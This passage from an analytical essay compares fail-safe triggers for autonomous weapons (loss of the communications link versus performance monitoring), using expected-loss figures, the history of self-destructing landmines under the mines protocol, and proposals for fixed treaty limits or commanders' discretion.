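In the first case, the performance-based trigger has an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.4 × 20 = 0.16 from missed faults and 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.10 from spurious trips. The control-loss trigger's expected loss is almost four times that total, because it gives up every sound attack to prevent a rare and moderate harm. In the city, the performance-based trigger's expected loss from missed faults alone is 4. Its monitor would have to catch 92% of degraded cases, instead of 60%, to match the control-loss trigger.

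The formula assumes that a healthy weapon never hits the wrong thing. If 1% of a healthy weapon's attacks did, the performance-based loss would rise by about 0.18 at sea and 0.81 in the city, and neither ranking would change. Changing V could matter more. If a gun defending a ship against incoming missiles holds fire, the ship may be lost, so V could be larger than H, and a performance-based trigger would then be better in all three cases.

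### When jamming also blinds the sensors

The third case has the same sea and targets as the first. Only q and d have changed, and neither change alone would make the control-loss trigger the better choice. If q rose to 0.1 and the monitor stayed as good as before, the performance-based trigger's loss would be 0.89, about the same as the control-loss trigger's 0.90. If the monitor got worse and q stayed at 0.02, the losses would be 0.42 and 0.98. With both changes, the performance-based trigger's loss rises to 1.69, and the control-loss trigger becomes the better choice.

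Engineers call this correlated failure, meaning that things fail together more often than they would by chance. An enemy who jams the link also has good reason to interfere with the weapon's navigation and sensors. Battle damage can break an antenna and a camera at once. In the Predator loss of 2017, a single fault may have destroyed both the link and the aircraft.

Losing the link is evidence that the weapon may be degraded. Suppose the weapon is degraded on 2% of missions, and the link fails on 50% of those missions but on only 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 missions, the link fails on 10 with a degraded weapon and 98 with a healthy one. A weapon that has lost its link therefore has a 10 in 108, or 9%, chance of being degraded, more than four times the overall rate.

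A test report that averages all flights could thus lead a navy to choose the wrong trigger. The performance-based trigger looks nearly four times better with the averages from the first case, but it is nearly twice as bad with the figures for jammed flights. To avoid this, evaluators would have to fly the weapon under jamming and record q and d for those flights alone.

### What the calculation omits

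An H of 100 implies that a hundred sound attacks make up for one harmful attack on a city, but under the law of war a commander cannot offset an unlawful attack with lawful ones. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urges governments to keep a draft ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit. Using a weapon with a low expected loss could still violate that ban, because a low average over many attacks does not make the effects of any one attack predictable.

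Performance-based triggers also face an ethical objection that a better monitor would not resolve. Boulanin and colleagues argue that distance in time, space and understanding weakens the connection between a person's intention and what the weapon does. A control-loss trigger keeps that distance short, while a performance-based trigger lets it grow for as long as the weapon seems to be working.

Escalation is hard to include in H because its worst outcomes are rare but extremely harmful. Suppose one in 100 harmful attacks at sea sinks a neutral ship and brings another country into the war, and that this is as bad as losing 10,000 sound attacks. That possibility adds 100 to H, bringing it to 120 in the first case. The control-loss trigger then comes out ahead, 0.98 to 1.06, even on an open sea with working sensors. Nobody can estimate a one-in-100 chance like this with any confidence, so this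 calculation can't settle which trigger is better.

The formula also leaves out any harm done by stopping. A control-loss trigger sets off the fallback action every time the link fails for good, whereas the performance-based trigger in the city case does so in only 15% of those failures. If each fallback did enough harm to outweigh the value of about 3.8 sound attacks, the performance-based trigger would be the better choice there. A drone that self-destructed over rooftops could easily do that much harm, so the choice between the triggers depends partly on the fallback action.

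### Four ways to combine them

The simplest combination lets either trigger stop the weapon. Once the link is gone, this design behaves like a control-loss trigger, so the performance monitor adds protection only while the link works. That may be worthwhile, because supervisors miss things. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula for the number of people needed to supervise robots safely, which is one per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. Ten patrol aircraft with one payload each would need 21 people, and armies want autonomous weapons partly to use far fewer. The combination also stops more missions by mistake. If each trigger wrongly ended 5% of missions, independently of the other, the pair would wrongly end almost 10%.

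In another design, losing the link tightens the monitor's threshold. The weapon may go on attacking, but only when its measurements are closer to normal than the monitor usually requires. The 9% figure above justifies this, since a weapon that has lost its link should be trusted less. The design needs no new sensors, only a second set of limits that the link timer switches on. It does not help when the recogniser makes a wrong identification with high confidence.

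Losing the link can also trigger tighter limits on the weapon's attacks. The Pentagon's 2012 rule did this for semi-autonomous weapons by limiting them to targets an operator had already selected. A designer could instead remove some types of target, shrink the area the weapon may attack or cut the number of attacks. Boulanin and colleagues recommend stricter limits of this kind wherever an enemy may jam the link.

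To compare the designs, suppose the tighter threshold catches 90% of degraded cases, or only 50% when sensors are blinded, and stops 40% of healthy cases. Suppose the narrower target list, used with the ordinary monitor, keeps 40% of sound attacks and removes 90% of harmful ones. The second column shows the tie described above, in which faults are more common but the monitor still works.

| Design | Open sea | Open sea, more faults | Open sea, blinded sensors | City |
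|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-loss trigger, or either trigger | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Performance-based trigger | 0.26 | 0.89 | 1.69 | 4.09 |
| Tighter threshold after link loss | 0.43 | 0.56 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Narrower targets after link loss | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Each design is the best in one column. This is partly luck in the choice of numbers, but it is reasonable that losing the link should restrict a weapon more when the weapon is likely to do more harm if degraded. The narrower target list is close to the best design in every column except the open sea where everything works, which makes it attractive to a force that doesn't know which column describes its situation.

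In its result with blinded sensors, however, the narrower list beats the control-loss trigger only if the list removes at least 80% of harmful attacks. A weapon that can't see properly may not be able to tell which targets are on the list, so the list may fall short of 80%. Limits on time and on the number of attacks do not have this problem.

In the fourth combination, people choose the weapon's response to a lost link before each mission. They can pick any of the designs in the table, so the combination's merits depend on who chooses and under what rules.

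### Limits that need neither a link nor a monitor

Pre-set limits on how long a weapon may attack and how many attacks it may make are a third safeguard, because they can still be enforced if the communications link is down and the target recogniser is wrong with high confidence. A limit on area is slightly weaker because the weapon needs to know its position.

CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former deputy defense secretary Robert Work, describes CAPTOR, a 1979 American deep-water mine that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, no civilians were underwater, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Given these limits, Work considers the risk of an unintended attack extremely low, although nobody could supervise the mine.

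LOCAAS was a small flying weapon that could travel 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It also had a fixed area, a time limit and a list of targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they worried about unintended attacks, especially as the search grew larger or longer. A data link could have reduced the risk, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something new to attack. CAPTOR's limits on area, time and target type were enough because little could go wrong within them.

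Landmines offer a longer record, since a mine has no communications link and no way to measure its own performance. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), sets numerical standards for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At least 90% must self-destruct within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup may fail in at most 1% of the mines that did not self-destruct. The protocol took effect in December 1998, and the United Nations treaty record lists 106 parties.

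Self-deactivation is a good backup for a mine's self-destruct mechanism. The protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of a component the mine needs, such as a battery. Self-destruction requires a working clock, but a battery runs down even if nothing else works. Some faults that prevent self-destruction, such as a dead battery, also deactivate the mine, so the two mechanisms are less likely to fail together. Designers of autonomous weapons could copy this by making the authority to attack depend on something that runs out.

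The protocol is less strict about other mines, and it does not cover anti-ship mines. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no maximum failure rate for them. An army may use hand-laid anti-personnel mines without either feature if it fences and monitors the area. If enemy action forces the army out, the protocol suspends those duties until it regains control, but losing control does not deactivate the mines.

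Self-destruct mechanisms have failed more often than their makers claimed. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) examined the 1991 Gulf War, in which American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines. The Pentagon put the failure rate at one in 10,000, which implies about 12 duds, but a contractor clearing one of Kuwait's seven sectors reported 1,977.

The Pentagon questioned the contractor's data, with some reason. The contractor listed 746 duds of one type of anti-tank mine, but American forces said they had fired only 432 of that type. Without that type, the total is still 1,231, about 100 times the expected number, and the Pentagon offered no figures of its own. According to a 1998 Army manual, 2 to 5% of mines fail to self-destruct, which would be 2,400 to 5,900 of the mines used. That range is much closer to the contractor's count than the expected number is.

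The duds don't show that the mines fell short of the protocol's standard, which would allow 11,800 unexploded mines after 30 days. The batteries in most of the duds had probably died by the time anyone cleared them, but the mines were still explosive. Former employees of the contractor told GAO that some seemed to go off by themselves more than a year after the war.

The gap between the test range and the battlefield matters most for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's mine office reported testing almost 67,000 mines over 14 years without leaving a live one. If those tests had matched combat conditions, they would have shown with 95% confidence that fewer than one mine in 22,000 stays live. Yet an Army study in 2000 found that more than 7% of one type of anti-tank mine were duds at short time settings, and more than 10% at long ones. Even a simple timer can perform much worse after someone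 fires it from a gun than it does in tests. In 2020 officials still put the chance that an anti-personnel mine would stay active past its set time at six in a million, according to The Washington Times (2020).

Self-destruction can also cause harm. Human Rights Watch's *Self-Destructing Mines Still Pose Significant Risks for Civilians* (2004) concedes that they may be safer than mines that last for decades, but warns that armies may scatter self-destructing mines in larger numbers. In March 2026, images appeared to show American anti-tank mines in a suburb of Shiraz, Iran, and Iranian state television said that several people had died. CBS News reported in *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* that it could not verify the images and that US Central Command declined to comment. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS that the self-destruct setting was one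 of the dangers, because a mine could explode hours or days later beside someone unaware of it.

### A fixed rule or the commander's choice

One paper argues that a blanket rule requiring live supervision and the power to deactivate every weapon would be "neither realistic nor desirable". One American bomb releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds, so supervising them would take 40 operators. Commanders who faced such a rule might use unguided weapons instead and kill more civilians. The example works well for weapons that finish within seconds of a human decision, but poorly for a weapon that searches for nine hours, because an operator would have time to step in and the situation would have time to change.

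In a 2026 article for Blaze Media, Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that commanders use the three settings that already govern air-defence crews. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Thibeau would allow the looser settings in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait and require a human to authorise each attack in downtown Tehran.

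These settings correspond roughly to the designs above. An autonomous weapon on "hold" that has lost its link cannot receive an order, so it stops, as it would with a control-loss trigger. "Tight" resembles a narrower target list. "Free" is harder to accept for a weapon without a link, because a fishing boat with no transponder would not be positively identified as friendly. A human crew could look at the boat and decline to fire. The Taiwan Strait is also one of the world's busiest shipping lanes in peacetime, so civilian traffic would be as low as Thibeau assumes only if merchant ships had time to leave.

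Thibeau answers the objection that commanders may choose badly by pointing out that the public already trusts them with the same choice for human forces, and that a named officer would be responsible for the decision. Those points are fair, but a human crew can correct a bad setting during the mission, whereas nobody can correct an autonomous weapon's setting once the link is gone.

Devitt suggests that commanders could make the advance decision more carefully by writing an "advance control directive". It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. Commanders would first watch the weapon in simulation, slowed down if it acts too fast for people to follow and sped up if it acts too slowly to hold their attention. They would then write down what it may do. For the patrol aircraft, a directive might allow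 attacks on a target the operator had chosen in the last two minutes, forbid new targets after that, and order the aircraft home if its position became uncertain. Investigators could compare the directive with what happened.

Devitt presents this as a method and does not specify the legal limits a directive would need. She also leaves open whether such weapons are predictable enough for a directive to work. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a patient's directive mainly affects the patient, whereas a commander's affects people who had no say in it. Neither kind of directive covers events its author did not foresee, such as a ceasefire at minute 15.

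The International Committee of the Red Cross wants fixed rules in a binding treaty. Its 2026 paper proposes banning autonomous weapons that people set off or that target people, and limiting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to civilian use before the strike. A weapon without a communications link could not be updated about the change, but this is less of a problem with warships, whose status rarely changes. Earlier drafts of the Geneva text also limited targets to objects that are military by nature, but the July 2026 draft dropped this restriction.

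Both camps' positions are compatible with a fixed limit on how loose a weapon's settings can be, with the commander choosing within that limit. The Red Cross proposals fix what a weapon may attack and leave much of the rest to the circumstances. Boulanin and colleagues, in a study the Red Cross co-produced, ran fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air, and concluded that no single combination of controls suits them all. Thibeau would let doctrine forbid the loosest settings wherever targets are hard to tell apart. Over a city, the loosest setting allowed would be a control-loss trigger with a safe fallback action.

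The history of mines is an argument for putting the ceiling in a treaty, because US rules on where commanders may use mines have changed with each administration while the requirement for a timer has stayed. In 2020 the Pentagon left the use of landmines to senior commanders. The Biden administration then prohibited anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth reversed that, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. Under the new Department of War memo, the military will decide limits on use case by case, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. But the memo keeps the protocol's requirement that scattered anti-personnel mines destroy and deactivate themselves, and cites the treaty as the reason.
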